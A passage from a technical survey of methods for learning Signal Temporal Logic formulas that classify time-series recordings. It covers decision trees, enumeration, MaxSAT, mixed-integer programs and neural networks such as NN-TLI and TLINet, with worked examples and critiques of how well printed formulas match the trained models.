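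To turn a tree into a formula, take every path that ends in a "faulty" leaf, join the tests along it with AND, and put NOT before each test that the path violates. Then join the paths with OR. Here the result is

F[0,10](T > 80) ∨ (¬F[0,10](T > 80) ∧ G[20,30](T > 60)).

The negated part is redundant because the left side already covers any recording that satisfies F[0,10](T > 80). The formula simplifies to F[0,10](T > 80) ∨ G[20,30](T > 60), which means the temperature goes above 80 in the first ten seconds or stays above 60 from second 20 to second 30.

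The 2016 version replaces the counts of signals in these measures with sums of robustness values, for the same reason that Kong and colleagues avoided plain counts. *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) uses ordinary counts with a better optimiser, particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far. This cut the average running time by a factor of 25.

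Both papers use the same two simulated data sets. The naval set has 2,000 ship tracks of 61 samples each. Half the ships are normal and head straight for a harbour, and the rest visit an island first or turn back to sea. The fuel set has 1,200 runs of a petrol engine's fuel controller, half of them with faults in one or both of two sensors. The EGO sensor measures oxygen left in the exhaust, and the MAP sensor measures air pressure at the engine's intake.

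On the fuel data, the 2016 trees had a cross-validated error rate of 3.5% with simple primitives and 5.4% with nested ones. (Cross-validation repeatedly learns from most of the data and tests on the part left out.) Each round took 18 minutes with simple primitives and 15 hours with nested ones. One of the nested primitives was G[11.35,59.55)F[0,0.03)(x₁ ≤ 0.99). The samples are about 0.3 seconds apart, so the inner window of 0.03 seconds adds nothing to a plain ALWAYS.

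Bombara and Belta then measured how the error on the training signals falls as trees get deeper. Across both data sets, trees of depth 1, which use a single test, misclassified 19% to 23% of signals, trees of depth 3 about 1%, and trees of depth 5 at most 0.6%. On the naval data, information gain did worse than misclassification gain at depth 1 but better at depths 3 and 5, as the temperature example would suggest.

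Low training error partly reflects noise that the tree has memorised, so they also prune. Pruning minimises the training error plus α times the number of leaves. On the fuel data, a tree of depth 5 gave a formula with five primitives, which misclassified 0.42% of the training runs and 2.50% of the test runs. Pruning left two primitives:

G[47.7,59.7](EGO > 0.285) ∧ G[8.45,59.5](EGO < 0.937).

In words, the oxygen reading stays above 0.285 for the last twelve seconds and below 0.937 for almost the whole run. If each primitive is one split, pruning removed three leaves and raised the training error by 2.08 percentage points, so pruning selects this tree for any α above about 0.007. Its test error was 1.67%, which is four mistakes instead of six in the 240 test runs per round. That difference is too small to show that the short formula is more accurate, but the three extra primitives brought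 no measurable improvement on new data.

The short formula does not include the MAP sensor, although one run in six had a fault in that sensor alone. If it missed all of those faults, its error would be around 17%, so it must detect most of them. The controller uses the MAP reading to decide how much fuel to inject, and a false reading presumably changes the oxygen in the exhaust. The formula is therefore good at detecting faults, but an engineer who used it to diagnose them would often replace the wrong sensor.

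The 2021 paper also describes a version that learns from signals one at a time. It adds a test at a leaf only when the best primitive's misclassification gain exceeds that of the next best by more than z/√(2n), where n is the number of signals at the leaf and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 200 signals, the required lead is 0.082. If no primitive has a large enough lead after a set number of signals, the algorithm chooses one anyway. On the fuel data, this version had an error rate of 1.92% and took 90 seconds.

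### Trying short formulas first

Trees can produce long formulas. In *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data Using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019) instead try every template from shortest to longest, counting atoms and operators, and stop at the first that works. Templates of length 1 are single atoms such as x > c. Adding NOT, EVENTUALLY or ALWAYS to an atom gives a template of length 2. Templates of length 3 are made by adding one of these operators to a template of length 2, or by joining two atoms with AND, OR, UNTIL or an implication.

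Filling the blanks relies on monotonicity. Raising c makes G[0,10](x > c) harder to satisfy, so all the positive signals satisfy it only up to some limit. If the lowest values of three positive signals are 4, 6 and 9, that limit is 4. The program sets c there and counts the negative signals that also satisfy the formula. With several blanks, the limit is a surface instead of a single number. The program finds a point on it by binary search along the diagonal of a box of possible settings, discards the corner where all settings are looser than that point and the corner where all are stricter, and continues in the rest of the box. It accepts the first formula with an error rate below 10%.

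Many templates are equivalent, such as x > c and ¬(x ≤ c), and fitting both wastes time. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so Mohammadinejad and colleagues use a shortcut they call a signature. They compute a template's robustness on a few random signals and parameter settings, typically three signals and five settings, and skip the template if all fifteen values match those of an earlier one. This shortcut could in principle discard a template that is not equivalent to any earlier one. It reduced running times by 6% to 21% in five experiments. The reduction was modest because the search usually ended after a handful of templates.

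| Data | Signals | Learned formula in words | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic steps and waves | 28 | Starts below −10.31 and goes above −8.75 within 39.58 time units | 0 | 74 min |
| Simulated train with normal or failed brakes | 200 | Speed stays above 34.26 m/s for 100 seconds | 4% (test) | 32 s |
| Phone sensor, person moving or still | 35 | Variation in acceleration stays above −0.65 | 0 | 22 s |
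| Robot arm, normal or collision during transfer | 38 | Force along x stays below 2 | 2.6% | 28 s |
| Robot arm, normal or collision in motion | 70 | Force along z is never negative in the first five samples | 0 | 23 s |

Most of these formulas have one atom and one operator. The first has two atoms, and the search took 48 templates and more than an hour to find it, even with only 28 signals. The sets of real recordings are also small. The phone experiment had ten test signals, and a formula with a true error rate of 26% would classify all ten correctly about 5% of the time.

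The paper's text gives the error for the robot transfers as under 0.1%, but its table lists 2.6% to 7.8%, depending on the sensor. The train formula is also odd, which people can notice only because the formula is readable. Normal trains cruise at about 25 metres per second, so either the formula describes the trains with failed brakes or its inequality is the wrong way round.

Another experiment ran a simulated controller on periodic inputs and labelled each input by whether the controller's output kept oscillating. The formula learned for inputs that cause oscillation is G[0,368]F[0,21](x ≥ 1), which requires that at every moment from 0 to 368, the input reaches at least 1 within the next 21 time units. Mohammadinejad and colleagues interpret this to mean that the input's period is below 42, which is too short for the controller to settle. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to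 describing how a given system responds to its inputs, though the system is a controller and not a classifier.

### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidate formulas. It scores them, discards the worst, and makes new ones by changing an operator in one formula or swapping parts between two. After many rounds, the pool contains formulas that a search building formulas in a fixed order might have missed.

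Nenzi and colleagues applied this approach to STL in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017). According to Bombara and Belta, their program builds structures from primitives, including ones with UNTIL, and somewhat favours simple formulas. To fill the blanks, it searches for settings that maximize the gap in robustness between normal and anomalous signals. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings from those already tried. Nenzi and colleagues reported perfect accuracy on the naval data in an average of 73 seconds.

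Bombara and Belta argue that genetic search allows more flexible structures than a tree but makes the numerical problem harder, because it has to set all the numbers in a formula together, using all the data every time. On the naval data, their trees took 35 seconds and had a training error of 0.55%. The genetic method was slower and more accurate, but it ran on a different machine, so these results do not settle the comparison.

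### Allowing for wrong labels

Labels are sometimes wrong, and some searches handle this badly. In the enumeration example above, one mislabelled signal with a lowest value of −50 would lower the threshold from 4 to −50. Methods that require a perfect fit instead have to lengthen the formula until it accounts for every wrong label.

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) search for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the signals, where the user chooses κ. Their method learns formulas in linear temporal logic rather than STL, and translates the search into a MaxSAT problem. This is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, in which hard conditions must hold and soft conditions carry weights. A solver finds the assignment that meets all the hard conditions and gives the greatest total weight of satisfied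 soft conditions.

1. Fix a formula size n, starting at 1. Size counts distinct subformulas, so (p UNTIL ALWAYS q) OR (EVENTUALLY ALWAYS q) has size 6, with the repeated part counted once.
2. Introduce variables for which operator or statement stands at each of the n positions, how the positions connect, and whether each subformula is true of each signal at each time.
3. Add hard conditions which ensure that the positions form a proper formula and that the truth values follow the rules of the logic.
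4. Add one soft condition per signal, that the whole formula gives the signal's label. With 100 signals, each has weight 0.01.
5. Run the solver. If the satisfied soft conditions have a total weight of at least 1 − κ, read off the formula. Otherwise, increase n by one and repeat.

The result is the smallest formula that stays within the limit, and no other formula of that size makes fewer mistakes. None of the methods described so far guarantees this. For larger formulas, the problem becomes too big for the solver, so a second algorithm builds a decision tree and uses MaxSAT to find a small formula for each node.

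*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarises a test on 148 sets of examples generated from 12 known formulas, with 5% of the labels flipped. With κ at 10%, the MaxSAT method was often orders of magnitude faster than its predecessor, which requires a perfect fit. It also usually found a formula in cases where the predecessor reached the 15-minute time limit.

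*MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to STL with solvers that also handle numerical comparisons. One experiment used data from an object-pushing robot that had learned its behaviour by trial and error. Clustering had sorted the robot's movements into four strategies, and the aim was to explain the rule behind each. Each search used 150 movements from one strategy and 150 from the others.

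For the third strategy, the program found F[1,3)(s₀ = 0), a formula of size 2 that requires the quantity s₀ to be zero at some moment from time 1 up to time 3. It misclassified 58 of the 300 movements (19.33%) and took 37 seconds to find. With a tighter limit, the program found a formula of size 3, which requires s₅ to stay above 0.003 until s₀ is zero. This search took 38 minutes, about 60 times as long, and the formula made 11 fewer mistakes. It still misclassified 47 movements, almost one in six, so it is at best a partial description of the strategy.

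### Choosing the whole tree at once

A tree that grows one test at a time can miss combinations of tests. Suppose a machine is faulty exactly when only one of its two valves opens, and each valve opens in half of all recordings, independently of the other. Testing either valve alone doesn't help separate faulty recordings from normal ones, so each test has a gain of zero, although a tree that tests both valves makes no mistakes.

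Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, choose all the tests in a tree together by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a tree of fixed depth, yes-or-no variables encode which primitive and interval each node uses and which class each leaf predicts. Each signal is treated as one unit of flow that enters at the root, goes left if it satisfies the test at a node and right if it does not, and can leave the tree only at a leaf that predicts its label. Maximising the total flow therefore maximises the number of correctly classified signals.

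The threshold only shifts the robustness of a primitive, so it doesn't complicate the constraints as it normally would. For F[a,b](x > c), the computer can calculate the highest value of x in advance for every signal and interval, and the solver only has to choose among the stored numbers and subtract c. A signal with 61 samples has 1,891 intervals. Liang and colleagues also halve the list of primitives by dropping every ALWAYS primitive, because swapping the two branches of an EVENTUALLY test has the same effect.

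The objective includes an optional term, weighted by λ, meant to discourage extra tests. As printed, the term is added to a quantity that the solver maximises, so it would reward extra tests instead. This error did not affect the results because λ was zero in all three experiments.

On the naval data, a tree of depth 2 produced a formula with only two primitives. The formula labels a ship normal if its y coordinate stays above 23.168 from step 13 to step 59 and its x coordinate stays below 25.483 from step 50 to step 59. In other words, a normal ship never goes down to the island and spends the end of the recording in the harbour. Liang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed boosted decision trees, which combine the votes of several small trees.

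The second data set has 200 simulated signals from a nuclear plant, in four classes of 50. A tree with seven tests classified all of them correctly, but the formula for the third class is hard to understand because it has three alternatives with three conditions each. The perfect score is also weak evidence of accuracy on new signals, since each signal has 275 samples and every test could use any of 37,950 intervals and any threshold. "Optimal" here means that no other tree of the same depth and with the same kinds of primitive does better on the signals used in the search.

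In the third experiment, nested primitives help separate triangular waves from flat-topped waves and constant signals in a set of 300 short artificial waves. The solver found a formula with two nested primitives that makes no mistakes. The main primitive is G[0,10]F[0,2](s ≤ 3.017), which requires the signal to come back down to 3.017 or below within two steps of every moment, so a flat top of three samples violates it.

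### Several formulas for the same recordings

Five of the methods' results on the naval data can be put side by side.

| Method | Year | Primitives in the printed formula | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, simple primitives | 2016 | 6 | 0.40% | 16 min |
| Tree, nested primitives | 2016 | 5 | 0.7% | 4 h |
| Genetic search | 2017 | not given by Bombara and Belta | 0 | 73 s |
| Tree, one signal at a time | 2021 | 4 | 1.95% | 140 s |
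| The same, stopped after 420 signals | 2021 | 3 | 2.25% | 30 s |

The times come from different computers and the errors from different test procedures, so small differences mean little. Wang and colleagues' 2026 result on ship tracks is for three classes, so it is not directly comparable. The table does show that formulas of quite different lengths, with different thresholds and time windows, can all classify around 98% or more of the same tracks correctly.

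Different formulas can make exactly the same number of errors. In the cattle experiment, both F[a,b)(y < c) and G[a,b)(y < c) separated all 600 tracks without a mistake once the program had filled in their blanks, and it chose the second, ALWAYS, because its cost function was slightly lower. An animal that went below the line only briefly could satisfy the first formula and violate the second, but no track in the data did. In the robot transfer experiment, one formula requires the torque around the x axis to stay above −14, and another requires the torque around the y axis to stay above −9. The two formulas refer to different sensors, but each misclassifies three of the 38 signals (7.8%), so their scores give no reason to prefer either one.

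The ship formulas also differ in what they imply for particular tracks. The three-primitive formula from 2021 accepts a ship as normal in either of two cases:

- Its x coordinate stays at or below 20.1 from second 191 to second 267, after having been above 43.2 at some moment between seconds 59 and 186.
- Its x coordinate is above 20.1 at some moment between seconds 191 and 267, and its y coordinate never goes above 32.2 between seconds 100 and 294.

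Suppose a ship sails in along y = 28 and stops at x = 28, just short of the harbour, for the last 100 seconds. It meets the second condition, so the 2021 formula classifies it as normal, as do both printed formulas from 2016. The two-primitive formula from 2024 classifies it as abnormal because x is above 25.483 at the end. Such a ship is plausible, since Bombara and colleagues noticed that some normal ships in the data stop soon after the passage between the island and the peninsula.

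If someone trained a neural network on these tracks, any of the formulas might agree with it on nearly every track. None of these papers trained such a network or compared a formula with one, so their error rates measure accuracy on the labels, not fidelity to a network. The same algorithms could search for a description of the network if its outputs replaced the labels, but ties like these would remain. Anyone with access to the network could then try to break them by running it on the track that stops at x = 28 and ruling out the formulas that disagree with its output.

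## Training formulas as neural networks

The searches described so far set a formula's thresholds and time bounds by trying out values or using a solver. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can instead adjust all of these numbers together. It calculates how a small change in each number would affect the loss, moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

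The rules for computing robustness have the layered form of a neural network. For F[0,4](x > 20) ∧ G[0,4](x < 23), the first layer computes x − 20 and 23 − x at every sample. The second layer takes the maximum of the x − 20 values and the minimum of the 23 − x values, and the third takes the smaller of the two results. A positive output puts the signal in the positive class. An atom's margin is a weighted sum of the channels minus a threshold, so an ordinary linear unit can compute it. After training, a reader can translate each unit back into a piece of a formula.

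### Why exact minimum and maximum hinder training

Subtracting the threshold of 20 from the earlier samples 18, 19, 21, 22 and 20 gives margins of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 0, with a maximum of 2. A small change to any sample except 22 leaves the maximum unchanged, so only one sample in five contributes to the gradient, or one in thousands for a long recording. The threshold still gets a gradient, because raising it by 0.1 lowers the maximum by 0.1. But the gradient doesn't indicate whether a different window or subformula would work better.

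*STLCG++* (2025) names two common smooth replacements for the maximum. Both have a sharpness setting, written β here:

- Log-sum-exp is (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₘ)).
- The softmax average is an average of the values in which each value x has a weight proportional to e^(βx).

With β = 1, log-sum-exp gives 2.45 for the five margins and the softmax average gives 1.45. Both approach the exact maximum as β grows, and practitioners commonly raise β during training. Negating every value, taking the smooth maximum, and negating the result gives a smooth minimum.

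An error in the size of the output may do no harm, but an error in its sign changes the predicted class. Take the formula F[0,1](x > 20) and a signal whose two samples are both 19.9. The margins are −0.1 and −0.1, so the formula is false. Log-sum-exp with a sharpness of 5 gives

(1/5) ln(e^(−0.5) + e^(−0.5)) = −0.1 + (ln 2)/5 = −0.1 + 0.139 ≈ +0.04.

The network therefore classifies the signal as satisfying a formula that it violates. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) points out that log-sum-exp over m values exceeds their maximum by up to (ln m)/β. The excess is largest when all the values are equal. With 60 samples and a sharpness β of 5, it can reach 0.82, so a signal could stay 0.8 below the threshold throughout and the network would still treat it as having crossed. With ALWAYS, the error is reversed, and a satisfied formula can be classified as violated. For example,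 two margins of +0.1 give −0.04.

### How NN-TLI and TLINet work

*Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) presents NN-TLI, a network that avoids these sign errors and learns the formula's structure as well as its numbers. Its four layers are atoms, temporal operators, ANDs and ORs. Each atom compares one channel with a learned threshold. A matrix of zeros and ones records which primitives each AND joins. For example, the rows 1 1 0 0 0 and 0 1 1 1 0 stand for (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄).

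NN-TLI can't nest temporal operators, and each operator applies to a single atom. To express "x and y are both above 1 at the same moment", NN-TLI needs a separate alternative for every moment. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) removed these restrictions. Its users choose the order in which to stack atom, temporal and Boolean layers, and an atom can combine several channels.

Both networks represent a time window by giving each sample a weight, 1 inside the window and 0 outside. They compute all the weights from two learned bounds, t₁ and t₂. The weights rise from 0 to 1 along a ramp of width η just before t₁ and fall again just after t₂, so that the bounds have a gradient. With η = 1 and t₁ = 3.5, sample 3 has weight 0.5. Moving t₁ to 3.7 lowers that weight to 0.3, and the effect on the loss shows whether a later start would help. A narrower ramp makes the window sharper, but if η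 is below 1, the ramp may contain no sample, and the bound then gets no gradient.

For the maximum inside a window, Li and colleagues introduced the sparse softmax:

1. Multiply each value by its window weight, which turns values outside the window into zero.
2. Divide the results by the size of the largest one (or by 1 if that is zero) and multiply by a constant h.
3. Give each of these rescaled values a softmax weight, proportional to e^(βx).
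4. Use these weights to average the original values inside the window.

The TLINet paper applies this to F[1,4](s > 1) and the signal 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0, −1. The margins inside the window are 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2, so the exact robustness is 0.1 and the formula is true. With β = 1, the ordinary softmax average is −0.246, which has the wrong sign. With h = 1, rescaling turns the margins into 1, −1, −10 and −20. Their weights are about 0.88, 0.12, 0 and 0, and the weighted average of the original margins is +0.076.

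Both papers prove that the sparse softmax is positive exactly when the true maximum is positive, provided that

h e^(βh) > (n − 1) / (eβ),

where n is the number of samples. If the maximum is positive, its rescaled value is h, so it contributes h e^(βh) to the weighted sum. Any other value x contributes x e^(βx), which is never lower than −1/(eβ). The condition ensures that n − 1 such terms can't outweigh the largest one. If no value is positive, no average of them can be positive either. The condition is easy to meet, since for 60 samples it is enough that βh = 2.3.

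For ALWAYS, the sparse softmax can give the wrong sign when the smallest margin is exactly zero. With margins of 0 and 1, its output is positive, but both papers count a minimum of zero as a violation. The 2022 proof omits this case. Otherwise, if every operator gives the right sign, the whole network does too, because whether a formula is true depends only on the signs of its parts.

TLINet chooses between maximum and minimum with a switch κ that is either 1 or −1. It outputs κ × max(κ × values), which is the maximum for κ = 1 and the minimum for κ = −1. Changing κ from −1 to 1 therefore turns ALWAYS into EVENTUALLY, or AND into OR. The network learns a probability and sets κ to 1 if the probability is at least 0.5, and to −1 otherwise. This rounding step has no useful gradient, so the program ignores the step when it calculates gradients, a technique called the straight-through estimator.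 NN-TLI uses the same technique for its matrix of zeros and ones.

For AND and OR, TLINet can also use an "averaged max". Each subformula has a probability of being included, and the module outputs the expected maximum over random selections. Suppose an OR has two candidates, one with robustness 2 and probability 0.4, and the other with robustness −1 and probability 0.9. The first is the maximum whenever it is included, and the second is the maximum only when it is included and the first is not, so the output is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.26. If the printed formula keeps only subformulas with a probability of at least 0.5, its robustness is −1. The averaged max is certain to have the right sign only when every probability is 0 or 1. Li and colleagues therefore add the sum of p(1 − p) to the loss, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1 but doesn't guarantee that they reach those values.

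The main part of the loss depends on the label y, which is 1 or −1, and the network's output r. NN-TLI uses e^(−yr), so an output of 2 gives a loss of 0.14 if the label is positive and 7.4 if it is negative. TLINet can use this loss or a hinge loss, which penalises any signal for which yr is less than a margin ε and includes a reward for larger ε. TLINet also adds a penalty for each subformula included. Wang and colleagues trained TLINet with the logistic loss instead in the conformal work described earlier.

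Converting the trained network to a formula means reading off the thresholds, window bounds and operators and dropping the subformulas whose gates are 0. One five-layer TLINet reduces to G[0,10]F[3,7](x < −0.7). NN-TLI adds a pruning step, which changes each 1 in the matrix to 0 in turn and keeps the change if the error rate stays the same. If that rate is above zero, the pruned formula can disagree with the network by making different mistakes, even though the error rate is unchanged.

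### Results on cars, ships and waves

Li and colleagues first tested NN-TLI on simulated driving, with 2,000 tracks for each of six behaviours. They trained it to tell pairs of behaviours apart and compared it with the same kind of network using the ordinary softmax average. Error rates differed between the easiest and hardest pairs by 10 percentage points for NN-TLI and 50 points for the ordinary softmax, which therefore did no better than guessing on at least one pair. To separate cars that go straight from cars that overtake, NN-TLI learned G[0,39](x > −1.97), which means the car never leaves its lane.

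Both papers also use the naval data from the previous section. Their baselines include boosted trees, a template search by Kong and colleagues, and the tree that learns from one signal at a time. The TLINet paper adds an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences that does not produce a formula.

| Method | Error | Time | Different atoms in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN-TLI | 0 | 12 s | 2 |
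| Ordinary softmax network | 0.75% | 86 s | 2 |
| TLINet, three layouts | 0 | 27, 103 and 129 s | 2 each |
| LSTM | 0 | 19 s | no formula |
| Boosted trees | 1.00% | 33 min | 3 |
| Tree, one signal at a time | 1.95% | 140 s | 4 |
| Template search | 8.85% | 17 min | 2 |

The networks' formulas are short and accurate, but their speed advantage depends on the baseline. The tree's figures come from Bombara and Belta's published results, so the times were measured on different computers. The comparison also leaves out their ordinary trees and the genetic search, which took about as long as the networks.

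The three TLINet layouts produced these formulas for a normal ship:

- F[55,60](x < 25.89) ∧ G[0,16](y > 23.77)
- F[58,60](x < 31.00) ∧ G[10,16](y > 24.60)
- F[49,55](x < 37.05) ∧ G[11,14](y > 23.71)

All three formulas require the ship to get close to the harbour late in the recording and stay clear of the island early on. But they differ on the ship from the previous section that sails in along y = 28 and stops at x = 28. The first formula classifies it as abnormal and the other two as normal. The LSTM can assign this ship only one class, so at least one formula must classify it differently from the LSTM, even though all four models have zero error on the recorded tracks.

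TLINet's ability to combine and nest operators matters more in the other two experiments. In one, a robot has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the data contain 1,000 successful and 1,000 unsuccessful tracks. After 122 seconds of training, TLINet had zero error with the formula

F[46,49](7.98 < x < 11.01 ∧ 8.00 < y < 10.55) ∧ G[1,49](x < 3.01 ∨ x > 6.00 ∨ y < 3.14 ∨ y > 4.97).

The first part requires the robot to be inside the target box at some moment near the end, and the second requires it to stay outside the obstacle. The formula is readable despite having eight atoms because the atoms describe the sides of two rectangles.

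The other experiment separates waves with a period of 20 steps from waves with a period of 40. One learned formula is G[0,31]F[8,20](y < −0.08), in which every inner window has 13 samples. A wave with the shorter period is positive for only about 10 steps at a time, so each window contains a negative value. The longer wave is positive for about 20 steps, so some windows contain none. In five rounds of cross-validation, TLINet had zero error every time and took 229 seconds on average. Three rounds produced a formula about low values and two a formula about high values, although the same property separates the classes.

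### Formulas with weights

Weighted STL gives each subformula and each moment an importance weight. Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, learn these weights and the atoms for a formula whose structure the user supplies. They replace AND and ALWAYS with a smooth minimum that also weights each value by its importance. They require that a subformula with zero weight has no effect, that a larger weight means more influence, and that the output rises when all the values rise. They don't require the output's sign to match whether the formula is true. With equal weights and their smoothing parameter σ set to 1, an ALWAYS over margins of 1 and −0.1 gives +0.17, although the formula is false.

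When weights differ greatly, it can be unclear whether to print the full formula or a shortened one that leaves out the times with small weights. Yan and Julius give an example in which the weights of G[0,4] are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.5 and 0.4984, and suggest checking only times 3 and 4. A signal that breaks the condition only at time 0 violates G[0,4] but satisfies the shortened G[3,4].

*Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (2022) notes that the soundness of a weighted formula depends on the functions chosen for the four operators. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's network predicts a separate time window for each signal, so the formula generally differs between signals.

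*Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) arranges weighted formulas in a decision tree. Each node describes the signal's raw values, their frequency spectrum, and the changes from one sample to the next. The classifier, NSTSC, chooses among several formula structures at each node. It computes a truth degree between 0 and 1 instead of robustness, and counts a formula as satisfied when the degree is 0.5 or more.

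The network's definitions of AND and OR make the printed formulas hard to trust. AND outputs A + β − 1 and OR outputs A + 1 − β, both cut off at 0 and 1, where A is the weighted average of the subformulas' truth degrees and β is a learned number that starts at 1. At β = 1, both operators output A. An AND with β = 0.8 is the same calculation as an OR with β = 1.2, so the printed symbol doesn't determine how the network combines its inputs. Suppose two equally weighted atoms under an OR have margins of 2.2 and −2.9, and β is 1. Their truth degrees are 0.90 and 0.05, which average 0.48, so the network treats the OR as violated although the first atom is clearly true.

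NSTSC averaged 84.66% accuracy on 85 public data sets, compared with 86.12% for the best of eight other classifiers. Yan and colleagues chose the model that did best on the test data and reported its accuracy on the same data, which biases the result upwards. They also predicted the stage of wound healing in 67 mice from four protein levels. NSTSC was 83.85% accurate, compared with 76.99% for the best other network, but accuracy varied widely between rounds of cross-validation (standard deviations of 9.4 and 5.0 points).

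The wound formulas contain many terms with small weights, which Yan and colleagues leave out when interpreting the formulas. In the remaining terms, the level of a protein called MMP.2 is below 12.6 in the first healing stage and above 17.8 in the third, which fits earlier biological findings.

They checked one such omission on a data set of beetle and fly outlines. The formula for flies has two main parts, with weights of 0.0029 and 0.9971, and removing the part with the smaller weight left the test accuracy unchanged. Their description of the formula in words also simplifies the other part. It states, among other things, that the outline's distance is above 0.1955 at every sample from 477 to 481. In the network, sample 479 has 82% of the weight in this condition and sample 477 has 0.5%. If an outline fails to exceed the threshold only at sample 477, the statement is false, but the network's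 output hardly changes.

### How far the printed formula can differ from the network

Some smoothing methods come with a proof about the sign of the output, but the proofs cover different conditions. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a smooth version of STL that includes UNTIL and irregularly spaced samples. The method changes a signal until it satisfies a given formula, and the paper tests it by planning a path for a medical robot. It uses log-sum-exp with a smoothing parameter γ = 1/β, and its soundness theorem describes the limit as γ approaches zero. At γ = 0.2 (a sharpness β of 5), the two margins of −0.1 still give about +0.04.

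Damera and colleagues also work on planning. Their replacement for the maximum and minimum never exceeds the exact value, so an output of zero or more guarantees that the formula is true. That guarantee is enough for a planner, which only needs to avoid accepting a bad path, but not for describing a classifier, because a signal that satisfies the formula by a small margin can have a negative output.

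| Method | What its proof says about the sign |
|---|---|
| NN-TLI | Correct if βh is large enough and all window weights and gates are 0 or 1, except when a minimum is exactly zero |
| TLINet | The same for temporal operators; for an averaged max, correct once all probabilities are 0 or 1 |
| Yan and Julius | No guarantee; the output approaches the exact minimum for equal weights as σ approaches zero |
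| NSTSC | No guarantee |
| GradSTL | Correct in the limit as γ approaches zero |
| Damera and colleagues | An output of zero or more means the formula is true, but a negative output doesn't mean it is false |

Even in NN-TLI and TLINet, the conditions can fail in practice. Li and colleagues describe the window weights as zeros and ones, but their equation gives samples on the ramp fractional weights. With η = 1 and t₁ = 4.6, sample 4 has weight 0.4. The printed formulas have whole-number bounds, so 4.6 presumably becomes 5, which excludes sample 4. If sample 4 is the only one above the threshold, the EVENTUALLY module gives a positive output, but the printed formula would be false.

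Windows that extend past the end of the recording cause a similar problem. One formula for the waves, G[10,45]F[5,16](y < 0.03), depends on values up to time 61, but the signals end at time 59. TLINet fills in the missing samples with values meant to have no effect on the result. Other software has to treat the missing samples the same way to get the same answers.

None of these papers reports how often a trained network and its printed formula agree. Where both have zero error on the same signals, they agree on all of them, but they may disagree on new signals. Li and colleagues applied the five wave formulas to signals with added noise, and the formulas misclassified 0.9% on average. They don't give the networks' error on the noisy signals, and even both error rates together would only put limits on how often the networks and formulas agree. It would be easy to count disagreements directly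 by having the network and the formula classify the same new signals.

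## Querying a black box about one decision

The methods described so far learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems* (Chiu, Le Ny and David, 2023) presents a method that instead generates new signals, runs the black box on each, and uses the outputs to explain single decisions, such as why an automatic gearbox downshifted at a particular moment. The article is also a chapter of Chiu's thesis.

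### Precision and coverage

The explanations are anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced to explain any kind of black box. Defining an anchor requires a perturbation distribution, a rule for generating random variants of the signal being explained. For a car, the rule might be to repeat the drive, setting the throttle at random every second.

Let f be the black box, x₀ the explained signal and z a random variant. For a formula A that is true of x₀,

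precision of A = P(f(z) = f(x₀), given that z satisfies A)

coverage of A = P(z satisfies A).

The formula is an anchor if its precision is at least a target τ, such as 99%. An anchor with greater coverage is better because it applies to more signals.

Suppose a model classified a temperature recording as "fault", and it gives the same answer to 400 of 1,000 random variants. Three formulas are true of the original recording:

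| Formula | Variants that satisfy it | "Fault" among these | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,10](T > 90) | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| F[0,10](T > 80) | 300 | 297 | 99% | 30% |
| F[0,10](T > 70) | 500 | 390 | 78% | 50% |

With τ at 99%, the thresholds of 90 and 80 both give anchors, and 80 is the better choice.

Because an anchor makes no prediction for signals that violate it, its precision can be much higher than its fidelity. If someone reads the formula as a complete rule, predicting "fault" when it is true and "no fault" when it is false, the fidelity is

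1 − q − c + 2pc,

where p is the precision, c the coverage and q the share of all variants that get the explained decision. For the threshold of 90, this is 1 − 0.4 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 65%, although the precision is 100%. A formula that is never true would reach 60%. For the threshold of 80, the fidelity is 89.4%.

### How the search works

Chiu builds anchors from primitives joined by AND. Each added primitive makes the formula stricter, so the coverage can only fall or stay the same, while the precision may rise. The program chooses the primitives with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. The nodes of the tree are formulas instead of board positions, and each move adds a primitive.

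The program first lists the candidate primitives, dividing each channel's range into equal steps to get a finite list of thresholds. It then keeps only the primitives that the explained signal satisfies with at least a minimum robustness. This removes about half of them, because F[a,b](x > c) and G[a,b](x ≤ c) can't both be true.

The search starts from a root formula that is true of every signal, and repeats a cycle of four steps called a roll-out:

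1. Selection: go down the tree from the root, always to the child with the highest value of p̂ + ε, until reaching a formula that has no samples yet. Here p̂ is the child's estimated precision and ε = √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of sampled signals counted as satisfying the child and N is the number for its parent. A child with no samples has an infinite ε, so the program tries every child once.
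2. Expansion: give the selected formula its own children, each of which joins it to one more candidate by AND. Leave out candidates that already follow from the formula. For example, F[0,1](x < 1) adds nothing to F[0,1](x < 0).
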